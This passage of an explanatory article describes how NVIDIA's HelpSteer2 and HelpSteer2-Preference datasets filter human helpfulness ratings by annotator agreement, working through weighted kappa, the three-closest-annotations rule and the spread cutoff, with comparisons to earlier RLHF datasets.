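# Filtering Human Preference Ratings by Annotator Agreement in Helpfulness Datasets

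## What are helpfulness annotations, and how is agreement between annotators measured?

Agreement filtering means keeping or dropping human judgments of a language model's answers according to how closely the annotators agree. Developers use it to prepare the judgments for training a reward model, which scores responses. They then use those scores to train or select language models. NVIDIA built a well-documented filter of this kind for HelpSteer2, an open dataset of 10,681 prompts with two responses each (Wang, Dong et al., *HelpSteer2*, 2024).

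A helpfulness annotation is one annotator's rating of a response to a prompt, or their choice between two responses. The annotator is usually a paid contractor. A task is a prompt with two responses that several annotators judge. Developers differ in how much they tell annotators about what "helpful" means. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers interpret the word as they saw fit, while NVIDIA wrote a definition for every score. Annotators disagree under either policy, so whoever prepares the data has to decide whether an odd judgment is a mistake or a sign that people want different things. Most of the dispute about filtering is over that decision.

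### From ratings to a reward model

For the original HelpSteer dataset, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, had annotators rate each response from 0 to 4 on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. HelpSteer2 kept the scale. For helpfulness the scores mean roughly this:

- 4: extremely helpful, and fully in the spirit of the request
- 3: mostly helpful, with some room for improvement
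- 2: partially helpful, but misses the overall goal in some way
- 1: borderline unhelpful, though usable in a small way
- 0: not useful at all

Neighbouring scores can be hard to tell apart. In one example from the HelpSteer2 guidelines, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer on whether a paragraph about a pop song contains religious comments. The bare answer "No" gets a 4 for helpfulness, and a full sentence with the same content gets a 3. An annotator who likes full sentences could easily reverse the two scores without misreading anything.

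A regression reward model learns to predict such ratings. It consists of a language model plus a linear layer that turns the model's internal representation at the end of the response into a number (in HelpSteer2, five numbers, one per attribute). Training reduces the squared error

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \left(r_\theta(x,y) - s\right)^2$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $s$ the human rating and $r_\theta(x,y)$ the model's prediction, with $\theta$ standing for the model's adjustable parameters. Disagreement has a simple effect on this loss. Suppose three annotators rate a response 4, 4 and 1, and all three ratings go into training. The prediction with the smallest total error is their mean, 3, which is a score that none of them gave.

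The other common format is a choice between two responses. NVIDIA collected these choices alongside the HelpSteer2 ratings and released them later in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024). The scale runs from −3 (response 1 is much better) to +3 (response 2 is much better). It has no zero because the researchers wanted annotators to look for small differences, so annotators could declare both responses invalid but could not call them equally good.

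Choices usually train a Bradley-Terry model, in which the difference between two scores predicts which response people prefer:

$$P(y_c \text{ preferred to } y_r) = \sigma\left(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_c$ is the response the annotator chose and $y_r$ the one the annotator rejected. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

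$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma\left(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\right)$$

If the chosen response scores one point higher than the rejected one, the model gives the human choice a probability of 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the probability is 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. When two of three annotators prefer the same response and all three choices enter training, the loss on that pair is lowest when the preferred response scores $\log 2$ (about 0.69) higher, which gives it a probability of two thirds. With a single majority label instead, training would keep widening the gap.

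This basic loss uses only which response was preferred. To include the strength of the preference, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues multiplied the loss by a factor $m$ of 1, 2 or 3, so a "much better" pair counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one. They also tried an older variant that subtracts $m$ inside the $\sigma$, which pushes the scores further apart when the preference is stronger.

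Bradley-Terry scores are relative to a prompt, while regression scores use a common scale and can be compared across prompts. Adding a constant to every Bradley-Terry score for one prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so a response that scores 4 on one prompt need not be better than one that scores 2 on another. Human ratings and preferences also differ. In HelpSteer2, the difference in helpfulness ratings correlates strongly with the stated preference (0.90), yet annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs with equal ratings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites work that found larger conflicts, in which preferences inferred from ratings disagreed significantly with those from rankings. Agreement on ratings therefore does not establish agreement on choices, even when the same people judge the same responses.

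### How the early datasets were labelled

The earlier projects mostly controlled quality by choosing and supervising annotators. At OpenAI, Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, relied on a contractor, Scale AI, which mixed in quality-control questions and threw away the data of workers it judged poor. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, set minimums for speed and agreement with the researchers, and fired the lowest performers during the project. Most comparisons of summaries went to a single labeler, but 10 to 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could see which labelers agreed with each other.

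That pool gave an early estimate of how much extra annotations help. On comparisons that several people had judged, single labelers agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority choice of three labelers agreed 77% of the time. The team still usually collected one label per comparison, to cover more comparisons.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022) hired about 40 contractors to label data for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. They chose the contractors with a screening test that measured, among other things, agreement with the researchers' own labels and sensitivity to harmful content. Each contractor ranked between 4 and 9 responses to a prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group, hired without the test to check whether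 the results generalised, agreed 77.3% of the time. These figures do not suggest that screening increased agreement between annotators, though it may have improved the labels in other ways.

Bai and colleagues did not filter workers by agreement when they built Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. They chose workers by spot-checking their writing, conjecturing that people who wrote well would also judge well. They hoped that diverse data and the wisdom of the crowd would be as valuable as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset. Agreement between the researchers and the workers was about 63%, which the researchers called poor. They did exclude comparisons where the worker expressed the weakest available preference, but this filter uses one worker's confidence, not agreement between annotators.

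Open Assistant, a volunteer project with more than 13,500 contributors, merged rankings from different annotators, including rankings that conflicted. It used a variant of Tideman's method, a voting rule that builds an overall order from pairwise majorities (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023, *OpenAssistant Conversations*). At least three annotators evaluated each message, according to *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025), a later eye-tracking study that reused the data.

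For the original HelpSteer, NVIDIA relied on preparing annotators and reviewing their work. It worked with about 200 annotators in the United States, again through Scale AI. Candidates passed preliminary assignments, including an English assessment, then took a training course that ended in a test on 35 sample responses. They rated each response independently of the others to the same prompt. NVIDIA preferred this to comparing responses because the workload then grows in proportion to the number of responses, whereas the number of possible pairs grows with its square. Each annotation went through at least two human reviews and some automated checks, and NVIDIA then ran its own checks. This produced 37,120 annotated responses.

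Only one annotator rated each response in HelpSteer, according to the later HelpSteer2 paper. A reviewer could catch a rating that broke the guidelines, but a single rating per response leaves no agreement to measure and no outlier to remove. The only agreement figure in the HelpSteer paper, a Fleiss' kappa of 0.383, comes from a separate exercise in which 12 volunteers ranked the answers of finished models.

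### What a filter can remove

When several people judge the same item, a developer can filter out individual annotations, whole tasks or annotators. Suppose five annotators rate a response 3, 3, 4, 4 and 0. The developer could drop only the 0, which keeps the response in the dataset and raises its mean rating from 2.8 to 3.5. The developer could instead decide that the response's quality is too uncertain and discard the whole task, including the prompt and the other response. A third option is to review the annotator who gave the 0. If that annotator's ratings are regularly far from everyone else's, the developer might remove all of that person's work, including judgments on tasks where the others were split and an extra opinion would have been useful.

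Dropping an annotator removes that person's standards from the entire dataset. Dropping a single annotation keeps the item but hides the disagreement from anyone who later uses only the aggregated label (the mean or majority vote of several annotations). Dropping tasks shrinks the dataset, and probably not at random, since prompts with no clear right answer are likely to produce more disagreement.

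HelpSteer2 filters at all these levels. In earlier work on summaries, Stiennon and colleagues found that removing workers with poor agreement did not help the reward model, and that removing labels in which the labeler had expressed low confidence made it less accurate. The low-confidence labels still improved the model, though less than confident ones did.

### Weighted kappa

Percentages of agreement are hard to compare because they depend on how often people would agree by chance. With two options, random choices match half the time. The 72.6% agreement among the InstructGPT contractors is therefore about 45% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, while the 63% between Anthropic's researchers and workers is only 26% of the way. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for two annotators, makes this correction. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and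 negative for anything lower.

On a scale from 0 to 4 there is a further complication, since a 3 against a 4 is a much smaller disagreement than a 0 against a 4. Quadratic-weighted kappa, or weighted kappa for short, takes account of this by squaring the differences. For $n$ items that annotator A rates $a_1,\dots,a_n$ and annotator B rates $b_1,\dots,b_n$,

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{observed mean squared difference}}{\text{expected mean squared difference}} = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2}{\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i\sum_j (a_i-b_j)^2}$$

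The numerator compares A's and B's ratings of the same item. The denominator compares every rating by A with every rating by B, regardless of item. This gives the difference one would expect if both annotators kept their habits, such as scoring generously, strictly or near the middle of the scale, but assigned their scores to items at random.

Here is a small example with five responses. In the second version B changes the last rating from 4 to 0.

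| Response | A | B | Squared difference | B, last rating changed | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Mean | | | 0.4 | | 3.6 |

The expected squared difference over all 25 pairings is 4.0 in both versions, so weighted kappa is $1 - 0.4/4.0 = 0.90$ at first and $1 - 3.6/4.0 = 0.10$ after the change. Changing one rating out of five reduces agreement from near-perfect to almost none. If B had moved the last rating only to 3, weighted kappa would have been 0.82. Ordinary Cohen's kappa falls from 0.50 to 0.25 in either case, because it counts only exact matches and so treats a near miss the same as a complete reversal.

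Filtering out the largest disagreements removes the terms that contribute most to the numerator, so weighted kappa will usually rise a great deal even if the filter affects few annotations.

Weighted kappa also depends on how varied the responses are. Suppose A rates five good responses 4, 4, 4, 4, 3 and B rates them 4, 4, 4, 3, 4. The observed squared difference is 0.4, the same as in the first version above, but the expected squared difference is 0.32, so weighted kappa is −0.25. Something similar probably happened with coherence in HelpSteer2. Most responses are coherent, with a mean score of 3.64 out of 4 in the final data. In the first round of collection, coherence had the lowest weighted kappa of the five attributes, 0.169, compared with 0.465 for helpfulness. Carelessness may explain some of that, but a narrow range of scores would produce a low value on its own.

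HelpSteer2 uses quadratic weighted Cohen's kappa, which needs only two ratings of an item at a time. It decided against Krippendorff's alpha and Fleiss' kappa, which handle more than two annotators, because any given group of its about 1,000 annotators rarely rated the same set of responses. It chose quadratic weighting because the scores are ordered. That is also a good reason to avoid Fleiss' kappa, whose standard form treats 0 and 4 as no further apart than 3 and 4. The case against Krippendorff's alpha is weaker, since alpha tolerates missing ratings and has versions for ordered scales. With squared differences, alpha also tends to give values close to weighted kappa, so the choice probably made little difference to the reported numbers.

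### Testing the reward model

Kappa describes only the labels, so researchers use benchmarks to test the reward models trained on them. Each benchmark item has a prompt, a better response and a worse one, and the model passes if it scores the better one higher. RewardBench has 2,985 such items in four categories: ordinary chat, harder chat with two good responses, safety, and reasoning in mathematics and code. A model trained on HelpSteer2 data had already reached 94.1% on it by October 2024, which leaves little room to measure improvement. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model detects subtle errors of content and how much style, such as length and formatting, affects its scores. JudgeBench uses difficult pairs from knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding in which only one response is objectively correct.

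## How does HelpSteer2 decide which ratings to keep?

For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA had at least three people rate each response and based the final label on the three who agreed most. If even those three were too far apart on helpfulness, it dropped the whole task. The original HelpSteer used only one annotator per response. NVIDIA changed this because early experiments had convinced its researchers that agreement between annotators was crucial for training, though they do not report those experiments.

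The procedure goes roughly like this:

1. Three annotators rate both responses to a prompt.
2. If their helpfulness ratings differ by more than 2 points, two more annotators join.
3. Scale AI, which supplied the annotators, reviews the work. It removes the annotations of people it considers untrusted or who consistently disagree with others.
4. NVIDIA keeps the three closest annotations, meaning the three that differ least from one another.
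5. NVIDIA removes the task if the three remaining helpfulness ratings of either response have a spread above 2. The spread is the highest rating minus the lowest.

Wang and colleagues do not make it entirely clear whether Scale AI removed annotators before or after NVIDIA chose the three closest annotations. They describe the choice first and the reviews second, but do not say that the steps happened in that order. The order matters because removing an annotator first leaves fewer ratings to choose from.

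### Collecting the ratings

Some of the filtering happened before annotators rated the responses. Over 95% of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people share their conversations with ChatGPT. NVIDIA removed prompts that were not in English or that contained code, because the annotators, all in the United States, had no programming expertise and could not be expected to know other languages. The guidelines also told annotators to flag and skip tasks that still required such skills, contained personal information, or asked about the assistant itself. These exclusions probably avoided a lot of uninformative disagreement, since two people who can't program might well give the same code a 4 and a 1.

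Annotators rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other, rather than independently, as in HelpSteer. Wang and colleagues say this produced better calibrated scores, since an annotator who finds one response much better than the other should rate it much higher. They say it also made careless work less likely and easier to spot. They reduced the number of responses per prompt from four to two to make the work less tiring.

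During collection, NVIDIA and Scale AI also clarified how the guidelines applied to difficult cases, such as how to rate helpfulness when the prompt is unclear and whether a coherence rating should take earlier turns into account. The coherence question must have come up often, since about 29% of the prompts have several turns. If a response is clear but contradicts something the assistant wrote two turns earlier, an annotator who reads only the response might give it a 4 for coherence, while one who reads the whole conversation might give it a 1. Both have worked carefully, and a clearer instruction would bring their ratings together without discarding either.

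The published guidelines include rules for several such cases. For example, if a task needs internet access, a response that declines for that reason should score higher than one that makes up facts.

On average, 3.41 annotators rated each sample (a response together with its prompt). If every sample had either three or five annotators, about 20% had five, since $(3.41-3)/2 \approx 0.2$. So the first three annotators differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness for roughly one sample in five.

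### Choosing the three closest annotations

In slides about the dataset, Wang and colleagues explain the choice to keep the three closest ratings with the example of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4. One of the first three annotators must have given the 4, because no more annotators would have been added if all three had given a 0. The first three ratings therefore had a spread of 4, and the two additional annotators both gave a 0. The mean of all five ratings is 0.8, which is close to "borderline unhelpful" on the helpfulness scale. The three closest ratings are all 0, so the label becomes 0, or "not useful at all".

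A simpler way to get the same result would be to take the median, which is also 0 and does not require anyone to decide which ratings are outliers. The two methods give different labels when opinion is more evenly divided. Here is the example from the slides with three further ones for comparison:

| Five ratings | Mean | Median | Three closest | Mean of the three closest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
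| 0, 0, 0, 4, 4 | 1.6 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1, 4, 4 | 1.8 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.33 |
| 0, 0, 2, 4, 4 | 2.0 | 2 | 0, 0, 2 or 2, 4, 4 | 0.67 or 3.33 |

With ratings of 0, 0, 1, 4 and 4, the label ends up near the bottom of the scale even though two of the five people gave the top score. Discarding both top scores is a much stronger intervention than dropping a single odd rating. This can happen in practice, since Wang and colleagues write that they often saw one or two of the five annotations differ drastically from the others.

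If the five ratings are 0, 0, 2, 4 and 4, the lowest three are exactly as close together as the highest three, so the label could be 0.67 or 3.33. Wang and colleagues do not give a rule for breaking ties. They also don't define closeness precisely, and it could be measured by spread or by average difference. Ties this extreme are probably rare, but anyone trying to reproduce the labels exactly would need to know the rule.

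### Removing tasks that are still split

Sometimes even the three closest annotations are far apart. Wang and colleagues give the example of helpfulness ratings of 1, 2 and 4. The spread is 3, so NVIDIA removes the task. NVIDIA requires both responses in a task to pass, so it also discards the other response, even if the annotators agreed perfectly about it.

Wang and colleagues chose a limit of 2 points as a compromise between keeping data and reducing noise. They acknowledge that annotators can disagree because the task is subjective or their preferences differ, as well as because someone misunderstood the instructions. The limit is fairly tolerant. It keeps a task if one annotator thinks a response is extremely helpful (4) and another thinks it misses the overall goal in some way (2), but removes the task if the second annotator finds the response borderline unhelpful (1). A limit of 1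 would keep only tasks with identical or neighbouring scores, while a limit of 3 would remove only tasks with both a 0 and a 4. Wang and colleagues do not report how much data these alternatives would have kept or how they would have affected the reward model, so there is no direct evidence that 2 is the best choice.

### How much data is left

The last step removed about 10% of the samples. The released dataset has 21,362 samples from 10,681 prompts, with 95% for training and 5% for validation. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a later study of disagreement in the unfiltered data, reports about 12,000 pairs of responses, which is consistent with these figures.

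The loss of individual annotations was much larger. Wang and colleagues estimate that NVIDIA and Scale AI excluded about half of all annotations at one stage or another. Since each remaining response should have three annotations, the final dataset rests on about 64,000 of them, which implies that annotators produced something like 128,000. (An annotation here includes all of a person's ratings of one response.)

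The two numerical rules account for less than half of this loss. Going from 3.41 annotations per sample to 3 removes 12% of the annotations, and then removing 10% of the samples brings the total to about 21%. The other 29 percentage points must have come from elsewhere, such as Scale AI's reviews or the removal of untrusted annotators. The reviews were as extensive as for HelpSteer, but Wang and colleagues do not report how many annotations each check removed. This makes the procedure hard to copy, because another developer could apply the rules about closeness and spread and still end up with a much less selective filter than NVIDIA's.

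To train a language model directly on pairs of better and worse responses, Wang and colleagues also had to discard every pair with equal helpfulness scores, which left 7,221 of about 10,150 training pairs. The annotators may have agreed closely on the discarded pairs, but their ratings did not show which response was better.

### How agreement changed

Wang and colleagues report weighted kappa at three stages. The "initial" values are for the first annotations they collected. The "after improvements" values reflect the clearer guidelines, the choice of the three closest annotations and Scale AI's checks. The "final" values are for the data left after NVIDIA removed tasks with a spread above 2. The table also shows how much kappa rose with that removal, and how strongly each attribute correlates with helpfulness in the final data.

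| Attribute | Initial | After improvements | Final | Rise from removing tasks | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 0.085 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 0.078 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.041 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.011 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.012 | 0.060 |

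Weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.706 to 0.791. Weighted kappa is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected squared differences between ratings, so that ratio fell from 0.294 to 0.209. If the expected differences stayed about the same, removing 10% of the samples eliminated 29% of the disagreement as kappa measures it. This does not show whether the labels also became better.

In this last step, NVIDIA checked only the spread in helpfulness ratings. Agreement on the other attributes rose roughly in proportion to their correlation with helpfulness. Correctness is almost the same as helpfulness in this dataset, so agreement on it rose nearly as much, while agreement on complexity and verbosity barely changed. Agreement on coherence ended at 0.428, far below helpfulness, probably in part because coherence scores fall in a narrow range.

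Suppose three annotators all rate a response 3 for helpfulness but rate its coherence 0, 2 and 4. The task passes because their helpfulness ratings have a spread of 0, and the reward model learns from a coherence label of 2. The less reliable labels have some influence on the overall score. For the reward model that NVIDIA built on Meta's language model Llama 3 70B, this score is a weighted sum of the predicted ratings, with weights of 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness, 0.45 for coherence, 0.55 for complexity and −0.4 for verbosity. A point of complexity therefore counts almost as much as a point of helpfulness, although annotators agreed much less about complexity.

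### Clearer guidelines or selection?

The larger rise in agreement on helpfulness, from 0.465 to 0.706, is harder to interpret because it could reflect clearer guidelines, which change the ratings people give, or selection, which changes which ratings count. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to both in the paper, but in the slides they attribute it only to making sure that annotators interpreted the guidelines correctly. There they list the removal of outlier annotations separately and give no kappa for it.

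Something that affected all the attributes probably caused most of the rise in agreement during the improvements. Agreement on verbosity rose by 0.194, about four fifths as much as agreement on helpfulness (0.241). When NVIDIA later removed tasks because of their helpfulness ratings, agreement on verbosity rose only about a seventh as much as agreement on helpfulness. If the earlier rise had come mainly from choosing annotations with similar helpfulness ratings, and if verbosity had responded in the same proportion, agreement on verbosity should have risen by about 0.03.

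Clearer guidelines are a good candidate for explaining the improved agreement, but removing careless annotators would also improve agreement on everything, as would choosing the three closest annotations by all five attributes instead of helpfulness alone. Selection alone can have a large effect. When Wang and colleagues applied similar rules to the preferences they had collected alongside the ratings, agreement rose steeply without any change to the guidelines. Separating the causes for the ratings would require the kappa of all annotations collected after the guidelines had improved, before anyone removed outliers or untrusted annotators, which they do not report.

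### Why does any task fail the last test?

There is a puzzle in the 10% figure that Wang and colleagues do not discuss. The following argument is not theirs, but it needs only simple arithmetic. Take any five ratings on the scale from 0 to 4 and put them in order, $r_1 \le r_2 \le r_3 \le r_4 \le r_5$. The lower three have a spread of $r_3 - r_1$ and the upper three a spread of $r_5 - r_3$. Both groups contain the middle rating, so the two spreads add up to the spread of all five:

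$$(r_3 - r_1) + (r_5 - r_3) = r_5 - r_1 \le 4$$

If both spreads were above 2, their sum would be above 4, which is impossible. At least one group of three therefore lies within 2 points. A response with five usable ratings cannot fail the last test if NVIDIA chooses its three by helpfulness alone. (With a limit of 1 it could fail, as the ratings 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 show.)

Even a fourth rating is usually enough. Take the 1, 2 and 4 from the slides. These ratings would bring in two more annotators, and any additional rating puts three of the four within 2 points:

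- a 0 gives 0, 1, 2
- a 1 gives 1, 1, 2
- a 2 gives 1, 2, 2
- a 3 gives 2, 3, 4
- a 4 gives 2, 4, 4

A set of four ratings fails only if it splits into two pairs that are far apart. There are six such combinations: (0, 0, 3, 3), (0, 0, 3, 4), (0, 0, 4, 4), (0, 1, 3, 4), (0, 1, 4, 4) and (1, 1, 4, 4).

A task also passes if its first three annotators were within 2 points of each other on both responses, unless someone later replaced their ratings. So nearly all the failures should come from the roughly 20% of tasks that went to five annotators, but those tasks should always pass. NVIDIA still removed 10% of the samples, about half as many as went to five annotators.

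One explanation is that many of these responses had fewer than five usable ratings. Annotators could skip tasks, and Scale AI removed some annotations and sometimes all of a person's work. The same annotators' preferences provide some evidence of such shortages. Wang and colleagues report that under 10% of samples had fewer than three useful preference annotations, because annotators had either skipped the task or declared both responses invalid. But annotators who declared both responses invalid may still have rated them, so this figure does not show how many ratings were missing.

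It is also possible that NVIDIA kept the same three annotators for both responses. A task with five complete sets of ratings could then fail, as in this invented example:

| Annotator | Helpfulness of response 1 | Helpfulness of response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 0 |
| D | 3 | 3 |
| E | 4 | 3 |

Each response passes on its own. Annotators B, C and D are within 2 points of each other on response 1, and annotators B, D and E agree exactly on response 2. But no group of three passes on both, because the only groups within 2 points on response 1 (A, B and C; B, C and D; and C, D and E) all include C, whose 0 for response 2 is 3 points below another member's rating. The slides weakly suggest that the same three annotators must pass on both responses, since Wang and colleagues write there of removing outliers at the level of the task. They may only have meant that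 they compared annotations within each task rather than judging annotators by their overall record.

Choosing the same three annotations for all five attributes would have a similar effect. Selecting them by overall agreement could favor three people whose ratings were close on correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity but 3 points apart on helpfulness over three who agreed only on helpfulness.

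Neither Wang and colleagues' appendices nor NVIDIA's documentation for the dataset explains the 10%. The appendices contain the full rating guidelines but no further details of the selection. The documentation describes the cutoff as removing differences of 2 points or more. If NVIDIA had removed spreads of exactly 2, five ratings could fail after all, but the paper and the slides both put the cutoff above 2, so the documentation is probably loosely worded.

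The explanation affects what kind of data the filter removes. If ratings were missing, many of the removed tasks may have been no more controversial than others the filter kept, and a few more annotations would have saved them. If NVIDIA required the same three annotators throughout, the filter also removed tasks in which most annotators agreed about each response but different people formed the majority each time. Zhang and colleagues have since released the individual annotations, including those for the removed tasks. Someone could probably find the answer by counting the ratings for each removed task and trying the different selection rules.

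## How have later datasets adopted or changed the filter?

NVIDIA applied the HelpSteer2 filter to two later datasets in which annotators chose between responses, HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference, and then adapted it to written comments. Skywork AI also filters by consensus, but among reward models instead of people. Although the rule looks similar across datasets, its effect depends heavily on the rating scale, the number of annotators and what they have to agree about.

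### From ratings to choices

HelpSteer2-Preference, released in October 2024, contains the choices annotators made between two responses after rating both for HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues had held this data back because they lacked the resources to show that the choices were useful. Annotators chose on the scale from −3 to +3 with no zero, where negative values favour response 1, and wrote a justification.

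The guidelines also ranked the criteria, with instruction following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. If a user asks for a five-day itinerary in Portugal that focuses on surfing, annotators should first check that the response is an itinerary, covers five days in Portugal and includes a lot of surfing. They should prefer a plainly formatted five-day plan to a beautifully formatted three-day one. The ranking probably prevents some disagreement, since annotators who notice the same faults don't have to decide for themselves which is worse.

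NVIDIA then filtered the choices as follows:

1. It dropped each "neither response is valid" vote and kept the task's other annotations.
2. It kept the three closest annotations.
3. It removed the task if those three had a spread above 2. This affected 10% of tasks.
4. It took the mean of the three and rounded it to the nearest whole number.
5. It removed the task if the result was 0. This affected 22% of the tasks that were left.

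Wang and colleagues give an example of each kind of removal. In the first, four annotators choose −3, −1, 2 and 3. The three closest annotations, −1, 2 and 3, have a spread of 4, so they remove the task. In the second, three annotators choose −1, −1 and 1. The spread is only 2, but the mean is −0.33, which rounds to 0. Wang and colleagues remove such tasks because they consider a preference near zero unreliable and fear that it would add noise to training.

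The two rules leave 7,118 pairs, 6,766 for training and 352 for validation. Together they remove about 30% of the tasks, three times the share that NVIDIA removed from HelpSteer2 for disagreement about helpfulness.

Weighted kappa for the raw choices was 0.489, close to the initial 0.465 for helpfulness ratings. Keeping the three closest annotations and removing tasks with a large spread raised it to 0.843, and removing the zeros raised it to 0.878. Wang and colleagues note that 0.878 is higher than the 0.791 for helpfulness in HelpSteer2. But HelpSteer2's filter did not include the last step, so 0.843 is the fairer comparison.

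The last step removes about twice as many tasks as the spread rule, yet kappa rises by only 0.035. This is partly because the scale skips zero, so −1 and 1 are 2 points apart, just like 1 and 3. Weighted kappa therefore treats two people who slightly prefer opposite responses as being as far apart as two people who prefer the same response, one slightly and the other strongly.

### What the two removal rules amount to

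On this scale, NVIDIA's two rules, one for large disagreements and the other for weak preferences, are equivalent to a single rule that keeps a task exactly when its three closest annotations all favour the same response. Wang and colleagues do not point this out, but it follows from the two rules.

A task passes both tests if all three annotations favour the same response. If they favour response 2, each annotation is 1, 2 or 3, so their spread is at most 2 and their mean is at least 1. The same reasoning applies to response 1 with the signs reversed.

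NVIDIA removes every task whose three annotations do not all favour the same response. In such a task, the lowest annotation is −1 or less and the highest is 1 or more, so the spread is at least 2. If the spread is above 2, NVIDIA removes the task for its spread. If it is exactly 2, the lowest is −1, the highest is 1, and the third is also −1 or 1. The mean is then $-\tfrac{1}{3}$ or $\tfrac{1}{3}$, and NVIDIA removes the task because the mean rounds to 0.

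Here are some possible sets of three, each of which could also occur with the signs reversed:

| Three closest annotations | Spread | Mean | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −1, 1 | 2 | −0.33 | removed, rounds to 0 |
| −1, 1, 2 | 3 | 0.67 | removed, spread above 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | kept with label 1 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 2 | 1.67 | kept with label 2 |
| 1, 3, 3 | 2 | 2.33 | kept with label 2 |

Once NVIDIA has chosen the three annotations for a task, the strength of the preferences affects the label but not whether the task stays in the dataset. For example, ratings of 1, 1 and 3 give a label of 2 ("better"), although two annotators chose "slightly better" and one chose "much better".

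Whether a task with a split vote passes the filter depends partly on how many annotations it has. NVIDIA always removes a task with three annotations that split two to one. If a task has five, at least three will favour the same response. Any three annotations on the same side have a spread of at most 2, while any mixed group has a spread of at least 2, so the same-side group is always at least as close together as a mixed one. Apart from ties, a task with five usable annotations therefore always stays, even if the vote was three to two. With four annotations, a three-to-one vote normally survives and an even split does not.

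The filter thus rejects a two-thirds majority but accepts a 60% majority. Many of the removed tasks could have passed with more annotators, but the HelpSteer2 procedure added annotators when the first three helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points, not when the annotators preferred different responses. Three annotators who chose −1, −1 and 1 probably gave similar helpfulness ratings, so their task would usually not have received more annotations.

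Ties between groups of ratings can produce odd results. If five annotators choose −1, 1, 1, 3 and 3, the groups (−1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 3) are equally close together. Picking the first would remove the task, even though four of the five annotators preferred response 2.

### When the closest three outvote the strongest two

Suppose five annotators choose −3, −3, 1, 1 and 1. The three closest annotations are all 1, so the task stays and its label is "response 2 is slightly better". The mean of all five annotations is −0.6, which indicates a preference for response 1 and would round to −1.

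The majority supports the filter's label here, as it always does on this scale, because a task with three, four or five annotations stays only if at least three people favour the same response. But the label doesn't show how strongly the minority felt. The two people who thought response 1 was much better may have noticed a factual error that the other three missed, or they may have misread the prompt. Someone who sees only the final label can't tell this task from one where all five people found response 2 slightly better, although a developer would probably want to review only the first.

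If only three annotators had rated a task, choosing −3, 1 and 1, NVIDIA would have removed it because the ratings have a spread of 4. With a second −3 and a third 1, NVIDIA would have kept the task, even though the vote is closer, at 3 to 2 instead of 2 to 1.

### What happens to near-ties

The last step of the filter removes the 22% of tasks with a preference of 0, which differ from the other tasks it removes. Typically, the three ratings are −1, −1 and 1, so the annotators agree that the responses are about equally good and disagree only about which is slightly better. Because the scale has no zero, they have to pick one, which produces disagreements that a neutral option might have avoided.

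Some of these tasks are not real ties. Wang and colleagues found that 7.4% of tasks, about a third of all the zeros, had a preference of 0 even though the two responses' helpfulness labels differed by at least a point. They think most of these zeros come from disagreements that cancel out in the average. On these tasks, one response still has a higher filtered rating, but the filtered choices provide nothing to train on, even though the same people supplied both.

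Neither rule can remove a bias that annotators share. Before removing the zeros, Wang and colleagues found that annotators preferred response 2 in 41.6% of tasks and response 1 in 36.5%. Most of the gap comes from slight preferences (18.5% for response 2 against 14.8% for response 1). Annotators may have favoured the response they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses. If three annotators favour response 2 only because they read it last, they agree with each other, so the task stays in the dataset.

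### A larger dataset with specialist annotators

NVIDIA excluded code and languages other than English from HelpSteer2 because the annotators couldn't judge them. It hired annotators qualified to judge both for its next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions judged 40,476 tasks. Those for science and mathematics needed a relevant degree, those for code needed work experience in software engineering, and those for the multilingual part had to be fluent in the language. They could search the internet but not use language models.

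The guidelines also became more specific. Annotators of multilingual tasks had to penalise responses in the wrong language, and annotators of coding tasks had to consider comments and style as well as correctness.

As before, each task had three to five annotators, and NVIDIA kept the three closest annotations and removed tasks with a spread above 2. It handled two other cases differently.
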